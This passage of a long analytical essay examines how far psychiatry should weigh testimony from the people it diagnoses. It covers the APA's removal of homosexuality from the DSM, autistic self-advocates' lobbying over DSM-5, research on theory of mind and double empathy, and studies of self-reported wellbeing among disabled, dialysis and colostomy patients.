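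In April 1974, 5,854 members voted for the change, 3,810 voted against and 367 abstained, which put 58% in favour (APA Foundation, *APA official ballot for amendments referendum*). Opponents later dismissed the result by saying that only 25% of members had voted, and Zachar and Kendler (2012) repeat this claim without correcting it in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets*. The claim is wrong, because Kihss (1974) reports 17,910 eligible voters in *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness*, which makes the turnout 56%.

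The undisclosed funding is a more serious complaint. An APA inquiry called the omission "unwise" but not unethical, and rejected Socarides's claim that disclosure would have reversed the result. A reversal would have required about 1,020 supporters of the change, more than one in six, to switch sides. Some might well have, since one signatory had privately warned that mentioning the gay group's role would be the "kiss of death".

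The referendum is therefore poor evidence of what psychiatrists believed about homosexuality. A psychiatrist who still thought it was a disorder could have voted for the change out of loyalty to the APA, as the letter suggested.

### The diagnoses that remained

The trustees replaced homosexuality with "sexual orientation disturbance", a diagnosis for people attracted to their own sex who were "disturbed by, in conflict with, or wish to change" their orientation. This allowed psychiatrists to keep treating gay people who wanted to become heterosexual. Gold had objected that heterosexuals could be in conflict over their orientation too, and that gay people who hated being gay might only have absorbed other people's bigotry.

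The third DSM (1980) renamed the diagnosis "ego-dystonic homosexuality", meaning homosexuality that the person does not want. Spitzer wrote in *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* (1981) that the underlying dispute was about the value of heterosexuality. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height had a mental disorder too. *Panelists Recount Events Leading to Deleting Homosexuality As a Psychiatric Disorder*, in Psychiatric News, reports that in 1986 a committee of gay and lesbian psychiatrists persuaded the people revising the manual to drop the diagnosis. They removed it in 1987.

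These leftover diagnoses complicate the claim that the APA simply learned to believe gay people. The APA took men at their word both when it stopped diagnosing those who said they were content and when it kept diagnosing those who said they wanted to change. When it dropped the diagnosis for men who wanted to change, it came closer to Gold's view that prejudice had shaped their wish. Gold's view resembles the argument from adaptive preferences, and if it was right to use that argument here, gay people benefited from an argument that gives some testimony less weight. These men's distress was still real, and a psychiatrist could treat it without regarding their orientation as its source.

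### Research, testimony and pressure

Research alone had very little effect on the manual between 1957 and 1970. Judd Marmor, an early critic of the diagnosis who later led the APA, came to his view by trying to change gay patients' orientation and finding it futile, according to Moment. Even without protests, more psychiatrists might have accepted the research as psychoanalysis declined, and the APA might then have dropped the diagnosis in a later edition. But research made the diagnosis harder to defend once psychiatrists were debating it. According to Bayer, some trustees privately thought homosexuality was a disorder but conceded that they lacked the evidence to show it.

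Pressure won gay people an audience more readily than it changed psychiatrists' minds. After the disruptions of 1970 and 1971, they had a place on the APA's programme, but the diagnosis remained. Psychoanalytic societies also lobbied the APA, to keep the diagnosis, and lost. One angry psychiatrist predicted that any group could now get its diagnosis removed by protesting, and asked, "Will schizophrenia be next?" Ex-patients were organising in the same years, but schizophrenia is still in the manual. The comparison is rough, because the ex-patients mainly protested against forced treatment rather than the list of diagnoses.

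Spitzer's reasoning might also have removed mild forms of some other sexual deviations, but nobody was campaigning for that, and the APA kept them in the manual. The cases suggest that removal required both a good argument and a campaign.

Testimony would probably have failed alone as well. Kameny had been calling homosexuality healthy since the early 1960s, but few psychiatrists paid attention until activists forced their way into the meetings. Without research to support them, Silverstein and O'Leary would have been asking the committee to trust people whose judgement the diagnosis put in doubt. But testimony did affect Spitzer, the psychiatrist who mattered most. Within about eight months, he heard the activists, read the studies and met gay colleagues. Bayer thinks the emotional impact of the gathering in Honolulu made Spitzer write the proposal, though his views had already changed a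 lot by then.

Testimony and research were also not entirely separate. Hooker's study began with a gay man's request and depended on gay volunteers, as Molldrem (2021) emphasises in *Beyond the Depathologization of Homosexuality*. Gay activists later brought the study to the committee's attention. Hooker needed only one healthy gay man to make her point, so every gay psychiatrist who was doing his job well was further evidence for it.

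Luck and internal politics helped too. Alfred Freedman, the APA's president in 1973, had won his election by three votes as the candidate of a reform group that wanted the association to take up social causes. Silverstein thinks the change might have come years later if Spitzer had not gone to the conference in New York. Testimony was probably necessary for a decision as early as 1973, but it could not have produced one without the protests and the research.

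Whether the testimony caused the removal is a separate question from how much weight it deserved. The protesters' shouting made psychiatrists listen, but it was not evidence that their claims were true. The claim that many gay people lived contented and capable lives deserved belief because Hooker's records and the psychiatrists' own colleagues supported it.

Better evidence about the causes might still exist. Dated drafts and letters could show whether Spitzer's views changed mainly after he read the research or after he met gay colleagues. If regional referendum results survive, historians could check whether support was higher where psychiatrists had heard gay speakers, although sympathetic branches were also more likely to invite them. The World Health Organization had access to the same research as the APA but kept homosexuality on its own list until 1992. This suggests that the American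 campaign did much to determine the timing, though the organisation rarely revises its list.

The APA missed the best opportunity to test the effect of testimony in 1973, when its leaders rejected Brill's proposal to survey a representative sample of members. It could have sent some members a summary of the research, others a transcript of Fryer's speech, others both and the rest neither, and then compared their answers. Researchers could still run that experiment with a diagnosis that people dispute today.

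## Autism: what self-advocates changed, whom they represented and which claims held up

The autistic activists who lobbied the APA between 2009 and 2012 wanted to keep their diagnosis and stop its criteria from being narrowed, whereas gay activists in the early 1970s had asked psychiatrists to remove homosexuality as a diagnosis. Autism is a lifelong condition that affects how people communicate and relate to others, and it usually brings intense interests, repetitive movements or a strong need for routine. Some autistic people lecture at universities, while others never speak and need care day and night, so an activist who speaks for all of them is making a large claim.

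### The neurodiversity movement

Autistic people began to organise separately from parents' groups in the early 1990s. Jim Sinclair co-founded their first organisation, Autism Network International, in 1992, as Kapp (2020) recounts in his *Introduction* to a collection of activists' histories. The word "neurodiversity" came from an autistic mailing list in 1998. It refers to variation in how people's brains work, and the movement that took up the word wants society to accommodate that variation.

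The movement opposes attempts to cure autism but supports therapies that build useful skills such as language. Kapp, who is autistic, writes that activists would happily cure the epilepsy and anxiety that often accompany autism. Activists also defend some behaviour that clinicians have tried to suppress, such as rocking or hand-flapping, which may help a person to calm down.

These activists dispute only part of the view that autism is a pathology. They agree with psychiatrists that autism is a real neurological difference and that it can disable people, but they deny that treatment should aim to make someone look less autistic. They also have a practical reason to keep the diagnosis, since it gives people access to services and legal protection.

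### The campaign over DSM-5

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), an American organisation run by and for autistic people, did most of the lobbying. Its president, Ari Ne'eman, dealt with the APA's work group on autism, and Steven Kapp, then a doctoral student, handled the research. The fullest account of the campaign is their own, *Lobbying Autism's Diagnostic Revision in the DSM-5* (Kapp and Ne'eman, 2020).

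The previous edition of the manual had three main autism diagnoses: autistic disorder, Asperger's syndrome (for people whose language had developed on time) and a residual category called PDD-NOS. The work group planned to merge them. ASAN agreed, partly because studies had found that the label people received depended more on which clinic they attended than on their traits. But ASAN was worried about the threshold for the merged diagnosis.

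The draft required all three of its listed social difficulties and at least two of its four kinds of restricted or repetitive behaviour. There are 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 ways to have two or more of the four behaviours, so 11 combinations qualified, compared with 2,027 under the old criteria. ASAN asked the group to require at least two of the three social difficulties instead, which would have allowed 4 × 11 = 44. These totals help to explain the alarm, but they exaggerate the change, because the new items were broader than the old ones and some combinations are much more common than others.

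The alarm grew in January 2012, when the *New York Times* reported a preliminary analysis by Fred Volkmar, a psychiatrist who had resigned from the work group, suggesting that about 75% of people with an Asperger's diagnosis and 85% of those with PDD-NOS would no longer qualify. Catherine Lord, who was still a member, objected that the data came from the 1990s and did not match the questions in the new criteria. In ASAN's policy brief *ASD in DSM-5* (2012), Kapp and Ne’eman also described the use of his 1993 sample as problematic, but they cited newer studies that likewise predicted some people would lose their diagnoses.

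ASAN also wanted the manual to help clinicians recognise autism in adults, women and ethnic minorities. It opposed a severity scale for autism because it expected insurers and officials to use the scale to refuse services. It also opposed any criteria for "recovery". Some of its members had been declared recovered as children but found as adults that the diagnosis still fitted them. ASAN believed they had learned to hide their traits, which took effort. Ne'eman compared such a person to someone who walks well with a crutch but still needs it.

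Gay activists had won a hearing by disrupting meetings. ASAN concluded that it had no similar leverage over the APA, so it relied on persuasion. Ne'eman addressed the work group in April 2010, and he and his colleagues sought out its members at conferences in three countries. Some members passed them confidential drafts, and ASAN replied with memos full of references. At a meeting in November 2011, Ne'eman peeked into the members' folders to check that each contained his latest memo. ASAN's 2012 brief had 216 citations. Ne'eman told members that he would make no "political/identity" arguments, only practical and research-based ones.

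First-person testimony still shaped the campaign, because ASAN used it to decide which research to look for. But when Ne'eman suggested that clinicians give more weight to what adults say about themselves, one member of the group refused. According to Ne'eman's notes, the member believed that many people wanted the diagnosis as a way out of "legal, workplace or marital" problems. Ne'eman replied that it was better to include a few people who did not fit than to exclude people who did. Whether he was right depends on how many people there were of each kind and how much each mistake would harm them, and neither side seems to have had figures.

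### What the lobbying achieved

The draft criteria said traits might not show fully until social demands exceeded a person's capacities. ASAN asked the group to add that coping mechanisms could also hide traits, and the final criteria say traits may be "masked by learned strategies". The group also allowed clinicians to diagnose autism from a person's history as well as present behaviour, and included no recovery criteria.

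It rejected the proposal to require two of the three social difficulties, and a fallback that would have applied only from age 14. It kept the severity scale because the APA insisted on one, but rewrote it in terms of how much support a person needs. It also dropped "fixated interests" from the scale and added a warning against using it to decide who gets services. Kapp and Ne'eman report that Australia's disability insurance scheme nevertheless treats the lowest level as usually disqualifying.

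Kapp and Ne'eman have an interest in showing that their lobbying worked. In The Transmitter's *Debate remains over changes in DSM-5 a decade on*, Lord confirms that Ne'eman lobbied for diagnosis by history and that the change was made. Amy Wetherby, another member of the group, says he raised many points that it considered seriously. The DSM-5 lists him as an adviser. The article is not fully independent, since it draws partly on Kapp and Ne'eman's chapter and neither gave an interview.

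Their other claims have weaker support. The sentence on masking closely resembles the one ASAN proposed, but the work group might have written something similar anyway, since it already wanted to get better at diagnosing adults and its members had their own words for the problem. ASAN did not bring about the merger, which the work group had proposed. Francesca Happé, one of the work group's members, defended it in 2011, arguing that there was too little evidence for separate conditions. ASAN seems to have changed the wording in several places that matter to adults seeking a diagnosis, but not the threshold.

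Later research suggests ASAN was right about where the threshold would exclude people. According to Kapp and Ne'eman, studies that applied both sets of criteria found that between 4% and just over 10% of autistic children no longer qualified. The share was about 20% among children with an Asperger's diagnosis, far below Volkmar's figure, but 75% among those with PDD-NOS. In one large study, more than 6.2% of autistic children failed only the social requirement, while fewer than 1.5% failed only the behavioural one.

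These figures do not show that the excluded children should have been diagnosed. A member of the work group provided better evidence on that point by testing the criteria on adults, and concluded that a looser threshold would correctly identify more autistic people without adding many false positives. People with the diagnosis predicted a fault in the criteria and researchers then checked the prediction, which is roughly what the middle view of testimony recommends.

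### Do autistic people lack a theory of mind?

For decades, the idea that autistic people lack a theory of mind gave many psychologists a reason to discount autistic testimony altogether. A theory of mind is the ability to work out what people believe, want and intend, and some psychologists include the ability to understand one's own mind. If autistic people lacked that ability too, they would be poor witnesses even about themselves.

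The claim began with a test that Simon Baron-Cohen and his colleagues published in 1985. A child watches a puppet called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. Another puppet, Anne, then moves the marble to a box, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the box" has failed to grasp that Sally holds a false belief. In the study, 16 of the 20 autistic children failed, while most of the other children passed. Baron-Cohen later wrote that "mindblindness" applied to everyone on the autistic spectrum.

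In *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) argue that the evidence does not support that claim. Children who are deaf or blind, or who have a language impairment, also often fail theory-of-mind tests, so failure is not specific to autism. Many autistic people pass the tests, so failure is not universal among them. Children's vocabulary predicts their scores better than an autism diagnosis does, which suggests that the tests partly measure language.

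They also found that several early results did not replicate. They report each as an effect size d, the difference between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations, which is negative where autistic people did worse.

| Test | Original d | Pooled d in replications | 99.9% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting pictures of a story about intentions in order | −1.71 | −0.04 | −0.69 to 0.61 |
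| Explaining why characters in "Strange Stories" say what they say | −1.70 | −0.23 | −0.48 to 0.02 |

The original effects were very large but came from small samples, and the replications show much smaller differences. But Gernsbacher and Yergeau go too far when they treat an interval that includes zero as showing no difference. They use 99.9% intervals, which are much wider than the usual 95% ones. The 95% interval for Strange Stories would run from about −0.38 to −0.08, which excludes zero, so the autistic participants probably did slightly worse.

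Their most damaging finding may be that scores on the different tests barely correlate. Across 27 samples, the correlation between people's scores on Strange Stories and their scores on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes was only 0.09. If both tests measured the same ability, people who did well on one should usually do well on the other.

Defenders of the original claim reply that the difficulty appears in all autistic people if researchers use "sensitive, age-appropriate tests". They say that autistic adults who pass the easier tests work out the answers by reasoning that other people do not need. Gernsbacher and Yergeau call the search for harder tests a "methodological arms race". If researchers dismiss a test as insensitive whenever autistic people pass it, no result can count against the theory. The insight argument has the same fault when its proponents treat every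 denial of illness as a symptom.

The defence still has some force. In one of the failed replications, the autistic participants got nearly everything right, and a test that easy cannot reveal a difference. ASAN made a very similar argument in its 2012 brief, where it told the work group that most autistic people have "severe deficits" in automatic social understanding but make up for them with conscious effort, so they may seem fine in a clinic. If masking can hide autism from a clinician, it might also hide a difficulty from a psychologist. Both claims need separate evidence of the hidden effort, such as slower answers or worse performance when a person is tired or distracted.

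In the same year as Gernsbacher and Yergeau's review, Tjasa Velikonja and colleagues pooled other studies of autistic adults. They found that autistic adults scored about one standard deviation lower than non-autistic adults on theory-of-mind tests, on average, a larger gap than for any other ability they examined. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, about 16% of autistic adults would still score above the non-autistic average.

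The claim that autistic people as a group lack a theory of mind is therefore false, although many probably find some theory-of-mind tasks harder than other people do. That difficulty is little reason to distrust what they say about their own lives, because nearly all the tasks test understanding of other people's minds.

### Is the difficulty in the mismatch?

In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued that when an autistic and a non-autistic person fail to understand each other, the failure is mutual. He called this the double empathy problem and defined it as a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors" (quoted in *The social self*, 2026). According to *Do you feel me?* (2024), he based the idea on his own experience, anecdotes and a small amount of interview research. Researchers can still test it, because it implies that two autistic people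 should understand each other about as well as two non-autistic people do, and that mixed pairs should do worse.

In 2020 Crompton, Ropar and colleagues tested how well autistic people pass information to each other and to non-autistic people in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*. They arranged 72 adults in nine chains of eight. Three chains were all autistic, three were all non-autistic, and three alternated autistic and non-autistic people. A researcher read the first person a story with 30 details about a bear's surreal adventure. That person retold it to the second, and so on down the chain. People passed on an average of 12.96 details in the autistic chains and 12.40 in the non-autistic ones, but only 8.92 in the mixed chains.

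The result fits Milton's prediction well, but it rests on only three mixed chains, and the first person in these passed on only about 14 or 15 details, compared with about 20 in a non-autistic chain. Crompton and colleagues' regression implies that mixed chains then lost details more slowly than non-autistic chains, about 1.58 with each person against 2.15, although they write that mixed chains lost details faster than the others. In all three mixed chains, the first person was not autistic and had heard the story directly from the researcher. These three people may have simplified the story for an autistic listener, which would support Milton, or they may have had worse memories. Crompton and colleagues tried to correct for the low starting point by scoring everyone as a percentage of what the first person in their chain had recalled. The mixed chains still came last, with 52%, against 59%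 for non-autistic and 64% for autistic chains.

Crompton, Foster and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a larger sample of 311 people in 54 chains, at three universities in Britain and the United States. The journal accepted their plan before they collected the data. Each chain passed on a story and a factual passage. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025) reports that mixed chains did not lose more information than the others. The data were more probable if the type of chain made no difference than if it did, by a factor of about 8 for the story and 125 for the factual passage.

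| Question | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Did autistic chains pass on less than non-autistic chains? | No | Not overall, but they lost details of the story faster |
| Did mixed chains pass on less than the others? | Yes | No |
| Did people in mixed chains report worse rapport than people in non-autistic chains? | Yes | Yes |
| Did they report worse rapport than people in autistic chains? | Perhaps, when listening | No clear difference |

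The larger experiment replicated the finding that autistic people pass information to one another about as well as non-autistic people do, but it did not find that chains mixing the two groups did worse. That earlier result was the evidence for a mismatch.

Autistic chains lost the story faster than non-autistic chains, which nobody had predicted. In the fitted model, they had lost about three more details by the sixth person. This could easily be chance, since the p-value was 0.042 and there was no such effect for the factual passage.

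The rapport results also support Milton's argument less than they first appear to. People in non-autistic chains gave the highest ratings. When telling the story, they rated rapport about 36 points higher, out of 500, than people in mixed chains and about 33 points higher than people in autistic chains. Crompton and colleagues write in their discussion that autistic people particularly enjoyed talking to other autistic people, but they found only a negligible difference between the autistic and mixed chains.

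The university's publicity gave a different impression. In *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate*, the University of Edinburgh announced that the findings "confirm" those of the smaller study. A summary by Edinburgh Neuroscience, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025), lists the results on rapport but leaves out the main result. The researchers were more candid on the Salvesen Mindroom Research Centre's page for their *Diversity in Social Intelligence Replication Project*, which states that the result contrasts with earlier findings.

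Crompton and colleagues suggest that differences in age, gender and background in the larger sample may have hidden the effect of a mismatch. They also suggest that younger participants may have masked more, and that retelling a story is too unlike a real conversation. Any of these could be true, but if the task is too artificial to reveal the effect of a mismatch, it may also be too artificial to reveal the social difficulties that clinicians describe. Supporters of double empathy can't use the task as strong evidence against a deficit and then dismiss it when it shows no mismatch effect.

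Other kinds of study also give mixed results. In *Do you feel me?*, non-autistic observers were worse at recognising emotions in photographs of autistic faces than of non-autistic ones, as Milton would expect. But autistic observers were just as bad at reading the autistic faces, which a mismatch does not explain. For *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023) showed 102 students videos of people getting to know each other. They consider the ratings of mixed pairs consistent with Milton's idea, though the students tended to like conversations between two non-autistic people best. *Turn-Taking Transitions in Conversations Among Autistic–Autistic, Non-Autistic–Non-Autistic, and Mixed-Neurotype Adult Pairs* (2026) reports that, in recorded conversations, mixed pairs left longer gaps between turns and autistic pairs left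 fewer gaps. Longer gaps suggest some awkwardness, but not necessarily misunderstanding.

Some of the confusion comes from the idea itself. In *The double empathy problem* (2024), Livingston, Hargitai and Shah complain that researchers define it poorly and mix it up with other concepts. Studies of rapport, memory and reading faces can all seem to support it, even though people could do well on one and badly on another. Bollen and van Grunsven's reply, *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, presents the idea as an urgently needed alternative to fallacies and injustices in mainstream autism research. Both sides may have a point. Milton was right to ask how well non-autistic people understand autistic people, which researchers had seldom tested, but the best experiment so far on passing information does not support his answer.

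### Whom the advocates represented

Autistic people disagreed about the DSM-5. Many of those with an Asperger's diagnosis opposed merging it into autism spectrum disorder, and for some of them the word had become an identity. Michael John Carley, who led GRASP, an organisation for people with Asperger's, told National Public Radio that he would find it hard to call himself autistic. He contrasted the public image of Asperger's, linked to Einstein and Edison, with that of someone who might need "adult diapers". He later argued mainly that the new criteria would exclude people, a worry ASAN shared.

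Ne'eman and Kapp also had Asperger's diagnoses. They thought it unfair to escape the stigma of autism by leaving other people to bear it. Their support for the merger is more credible because they were giving up a label that many people in their position valued.

The work group heard from Ne'eman in person and from Carley by telephone at its last meeting before it settled the criteria. The two disagreed, so the group could not have decided the question by deferring to autistic people. It could turn to research, which showed that clinicians were applying the three labels inconsistently. That was a good reason to stop treating Asperger's as a separate medical condition, but it did not settle what people should call themselves.

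Parents were sometimes allies. In January 2012 ASAN and the Autism Society of America, a larger group led by parents, jointly asked the APA to interpret the diagnosis broadly. Kapp and Ne'eman describe their relations with the society as an "uneasy détente" and say it relied on ASAN's knowledge of the research and the law. Both groups feared people would lose services, so they could work together without agreeing about what autism is.

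It is harder to say how well ASAN represented people who speak little or need constant care. Kapp writes that the movement fights for them, and that some of its activists have intellectual disabilities or do not speak. ASAN's leaders and members included people with each of the three old diagnoses. Some of its requests served people unlike its two lead lobbyists. For example, at ASAN's urging, the DSM-5 advises clinicians that people with limited language may do better on untimed tests that do not require speech.

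But the wording on masking mostly helps people who can pass as non-autistic. The broad diagnosis that protects them may disadvantage others. Lord told The Transmitter that clinicians now use the word autism to "describe an incredible range" of people, and that this has caused confusion. The manual lets clinicians add that a person has an intellectual disability, but she says nobody uses the resulting long phrases. When a mother looks for a residential home for her adult son, the home may learn very little about him from the diagnosis "autism spectrum disorder."

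The research leaves out many of the same people. The 2025 experiment's finding that autistic people pass on information as well as anyone else comes from a fairly unusual group. The autistic participants had an average IQ of 118, and everyone took part by speaking. Crompton and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the results would hold for people with an intellectual disability or people who communicate without speech.

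In 2021 a commission set up by *The Lancet* proposed the term "profound autism" for people who need constant supervision or care. Kapp (2023) explains in *Profound Concerns about “Profound Autism”* that the commission expected these people usually to have a significant intellectual disability, to have little or no language and to be unable to advocate for themselves. Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science Foundation, has suggested returning to a more divided spectrum. Supporters of the term hope it will direct research and services to people overlooked within the broad category of autism.

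Kapp objects that people with little speech can communicate, especially with a partner who responds to them, and that some do advocate for themselves. He also argues that they need nonverbal tests to show what they can do, so a low score may partly reflect the wrong test. Mary Doherty, who founded a group for autistic doctors, accuses those who want to divide the spectrum of "weaponizing" the differences between autistic people.

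The commission's description of the group's members as unable to speak for themselves deserves particular suspicion, because it makes it easy to dismiss anyone who does so as not really belonging to the group. The need for constant care is a better criterion, because others can check it without deciding in advance whether the person's testimony counts. However, Kapp's evidence that some people with little speech can advocate for themselves does not show that all of them can, or that they would agree with ASAN.

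The DSM still has a single autism diagnosis, but researchers now use the narrower term "profound autism". *New research examines biological causes of profound autism* (WFSU News, August 2026) describes how scientists traced around 100 genes linked to profound autism to a smaller set of biological pathways. The same month, *Has autism spectrum become too wide?* (Carey, 2026) reported a prominent psychologist's call to overhaul the definition of autism.

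There is no settled definition of profound autism. In 2023 researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that about 27% of autistic eight-year-olds had it, using a definition based on IQ and speech. According to The Transmitter's *Prevalence of profound autism declines with new definition* (2026), a newer CDC study that also used adaptive scores, which measure everyday skills such as dressing and washing, produced a lower figure.

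Researchers could ask some of the people concerned what they think of their care, with pictures or a speech device, and check that a helper is not steering the answers. Even the best methods will probably leave out people who cannot answer a question about a diagnosis in any form. Their parents know what a day's care involves, and autistic adults who speak may recognise why a noise or a change of routine upsets them. Either group may be wrong about what such a person wants, and the person cannot correct them.

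## How accurate are people's reports about their own conditions and choices?

People may answer questions about their own lives wrongly. No blood test measures wellbeing, so researchers mostly check these answers against one another. For example, they compare what patients say with what healthy people expect, or what someone says after an injury with what they said before it.

### Wellbeing with an illness or disability

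In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported on interviews with 153 disabled people. According to *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the "disability paradox", because outsiders expect such lives to go badly. *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease* reports that the people who gave more negative answers often mentioned pain and fatigue. The interviewees' answers therefore seem to have depended on how their lives were going, and not only on a wish to sound cheerful.

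It is less clear what disabled people mean when they call their lives good. *A Matter of Taste?*, about people with the paralysing disease ALS who live with a feeding tube, argues that people asked about their quality of life name the good things they still experience, without weighing these against the bad things or their earlier lives. If so, someone who calls her life good is saying that she enjoys a lot of it, and we can't tell from her answer how much she has lost through her disability.

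In *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021), 82.4% of the 714 American physicians surveyed rated the overall quality of life of people with significant disability as "a little worse" or "a lot worse" than that of people without disability. The survey covered seven specialties and had a response rate of 61%. Physicians who had a significant disability themselves, or a relative with one, gave almost the same answers as the rest.

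This is consistent with Albrecht and Devlieger's finding, since most disabled people could have good lives that are still, on average, somewhat worse than other people's. The question about quality of life also covered disability in general, although other parts of the survey dealt with particular kinds. But a belief about the average can do harm when a doctor relies on it instead of asking the patient. Iezzoni and colleagues describe doctors who assumed that nobody with a spinal cord injury can feel pain below the injury, and so refused local anaesthetic for procedures such as skin biopsies. Some of their patients were in excruciating pain. According to *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care* (2025), similar assumptions can lead to conflict between clinicians and families over whether to continue treatment. *Attitudes of healthcare professionals towards persons with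 disabilities* (2026), a review of research from 2015 to 2025, finds that negative attitudes persist.

Patients might also exaggerate how well they feel, perhaps to avoid seeming ungrateful to the people who look after them. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tested this with 49 people with kidney failure who needed a machine to filter their blood three times a week. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and similar age and education. Everyone carried a handheld computer for a week. In most cases it beeped at a random moment in every 90 minutes of the day, and they rated their mood just before the beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Each person answered about 40 times.

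| Average mood | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| The same week, as they recalled it afterwards | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| As they imagined it in a described life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| As they imagined it if they had never had kidney disease | 1.16 | Not asked |

The healthy people expected to be unhappy on dialysis, but the patients' average mood was clearly positive, and the gap between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. The patients also remembered their week accurately. However, they probably overestimated how happy they would have been without kidney disease, because their estimates were well above how happy the healthy people actually were.

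Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, which would matter if unhappy patients were more likely to refuse. Riis and colleagues gave a short questionnaire to many of those who refused, and their average mood was 0.74, much like the participants'. A harder problem is that long illness might lower people's standards, as the argument from adaptive preferences suggests, so that they call a mediocre hour "pleasant". Riis and colleagues could not rule this out but doubt it, because in their other research patients and healthy people disagreed even more when the scale's points were well defined. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* also concludes that shifting standards cannot be the main explanation, though it notes that people answer differently when they know they are being surveyed as patients.

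However, studies that follow people over time have found that life satisfaction falls after people become disabled and, on average, recovers only partly. The psychologist Richard Lucas used two national surveys, one German and one British, that question the same people repeatedly and so recorded their life satisfaction before and after major events (Association for Psychological Science, *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick*). In one survey he followed 679 people who became disabled, for about seven years on either side of the onset. In the other he followed 272 people for shorter periods. Their satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) found more recovery, about 30% to 50% of the loss, depending on the severity of the disability. The effect also varies a good deal from person to person. *An investigation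 of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites evidence that satisfaction falls more steeply for people who become disabled when young or old than for those who do so in mid-life.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The dialysis study could reliably detect only mood gaps of at least 0.23 points, about half a standard deviation of the participants' average moods. It could easily have missed a loss at the lower end of Lucas's range.

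Mood and life satisfaction can also differ. A patient who is enjoying a television programme during dialysis will report a pleasant mood if the computer beeps, but if asked about her life as a whole, she may think of the job she gave up. Riis and colleagues acknowledge that people also value meaning, achievement and identity, which may have little to do with mood. Their own data do not show such a split, though. They asked about life satisfaction at one beep in ten and found no clear difference between patients and healthy people there either, but with so few participants they could have missed one. They also cite a 1978 survey in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. The patients thought dialysis had affected their lives, but they rated those lives higher than outsiders did.

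Even a lasting average loss is weak evidence of how satisfied a particular patient is. Suppose life satisfaction follows a bell curve with the same spread before and after people become disabled. If the average fell by 0.40 standard deviations, about 34% of them would still be more satisfied than the average person had been beforehand, and if it fell by 1.27, about 10% would be. A doctor can therefore be right that disability tends to make people less satisfied and still have no good reason to contradict a disabled patient who says she is content.

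### Current and former patients

In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) tested whether people who have lived both with and without a condition are the best judges of how bad it is. They studied 195 patients who had had a colostomy, in which a surgeon brings the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. Of these patients, 100 had since had the operation reversed. The researchers asked the patients how much of their remaining life they would give up to live without a colostomy. Someone who thinks eight years without one are as good as ten years with one gives life with a colostomy a value of 0.8.

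The former patients gave much lower values than the current ones. Although they had lived with a colostomy, their values were close to those of 567 members of the public. Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients did not remember what it had been like and relied instead on a theory of how bad it must have been.

Another explanation is that they remembered correctly. Their colostomies had been reversible, and people may find those harder to live with. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) followed 71 patients for six months after surgery that gave them a colostomy or a similar opening from the small bowel. Among the 30 whose condition was permanent, life satisfaction rose from 4.06 to 4.52 on a scale from 1 to 7. Among the 41 who could hope for a reversal, it fell from 4.44 to 3.95, although they reported no more trouble from symptoms. Perhaps people put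 off getting used to something they expect to end.

If so, the former patients in the 2006 study may have had a worse time than the people who still had a colostomy. But the evidence for this is thin. Only 14 people with a reversible condition gave usable answers both at the start and at six months. Others had already had their reversal by then, so some of those who remained may simply have been disappointed that they were still waiting.

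More recent research shows how much people's choices depend on what they live with. Miles, Steele and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences for treatment outcomes in rectal cancer*, asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary treatments that differed in the risk of the cancer returning, in bowel problems and in whether they left a permanent stoma (the opening in the abdomen). The 269 patients who had a stoma did not choose treatments to avoid one. The 372 patients without a stoma would accept a risk of recurrence 16.3 percentage points higher to avoid it, and 204 people who had never had cancer would accept 13.8 points. (The first of these figures is slightly larger than any difference in risk that the researchers offered, so it involves some extrapolation.)

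The patients without a stoma, nearly half of whom had serious bowel problems, minded urgency and leakage less than the people without cancer did. Each group of patients was more tolerant of the outcome it was living with. They may have discovered that it was bearable or may have been defending the treatment they had received, and a survey at a single point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations. In one study described in *Expectations of outcomes in patients with colorectal cancer*, about 55% of patients said living with a stoma had been better than they expected.

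Suppose a court has to set compensation for a woman left with a permanent colostomy by a surgical mistake. People who have had a permanent colostomy for years are the best guide to what her daily life will be like, but they are less reliable about what she has lost, because they too must remember or imagine life without one. Former patients must instead remember life with one. The court would do better to use people's ratings of the life they are living at the time. It could compare how satisfied people with a permanent colostomy are with how satisfied similar people without one are or, better still, compare ratings from the same people before and after surgery.

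The same caution applies to people who have recovered from a psychiatric condition or lost a diagnosis. They have lived both with and without it, but they have to rely on memory for the earlier period, and by the time they describe it they may have adopted their doctors' or an activist group's theory of it.

### Autistic people's reports of their own traits

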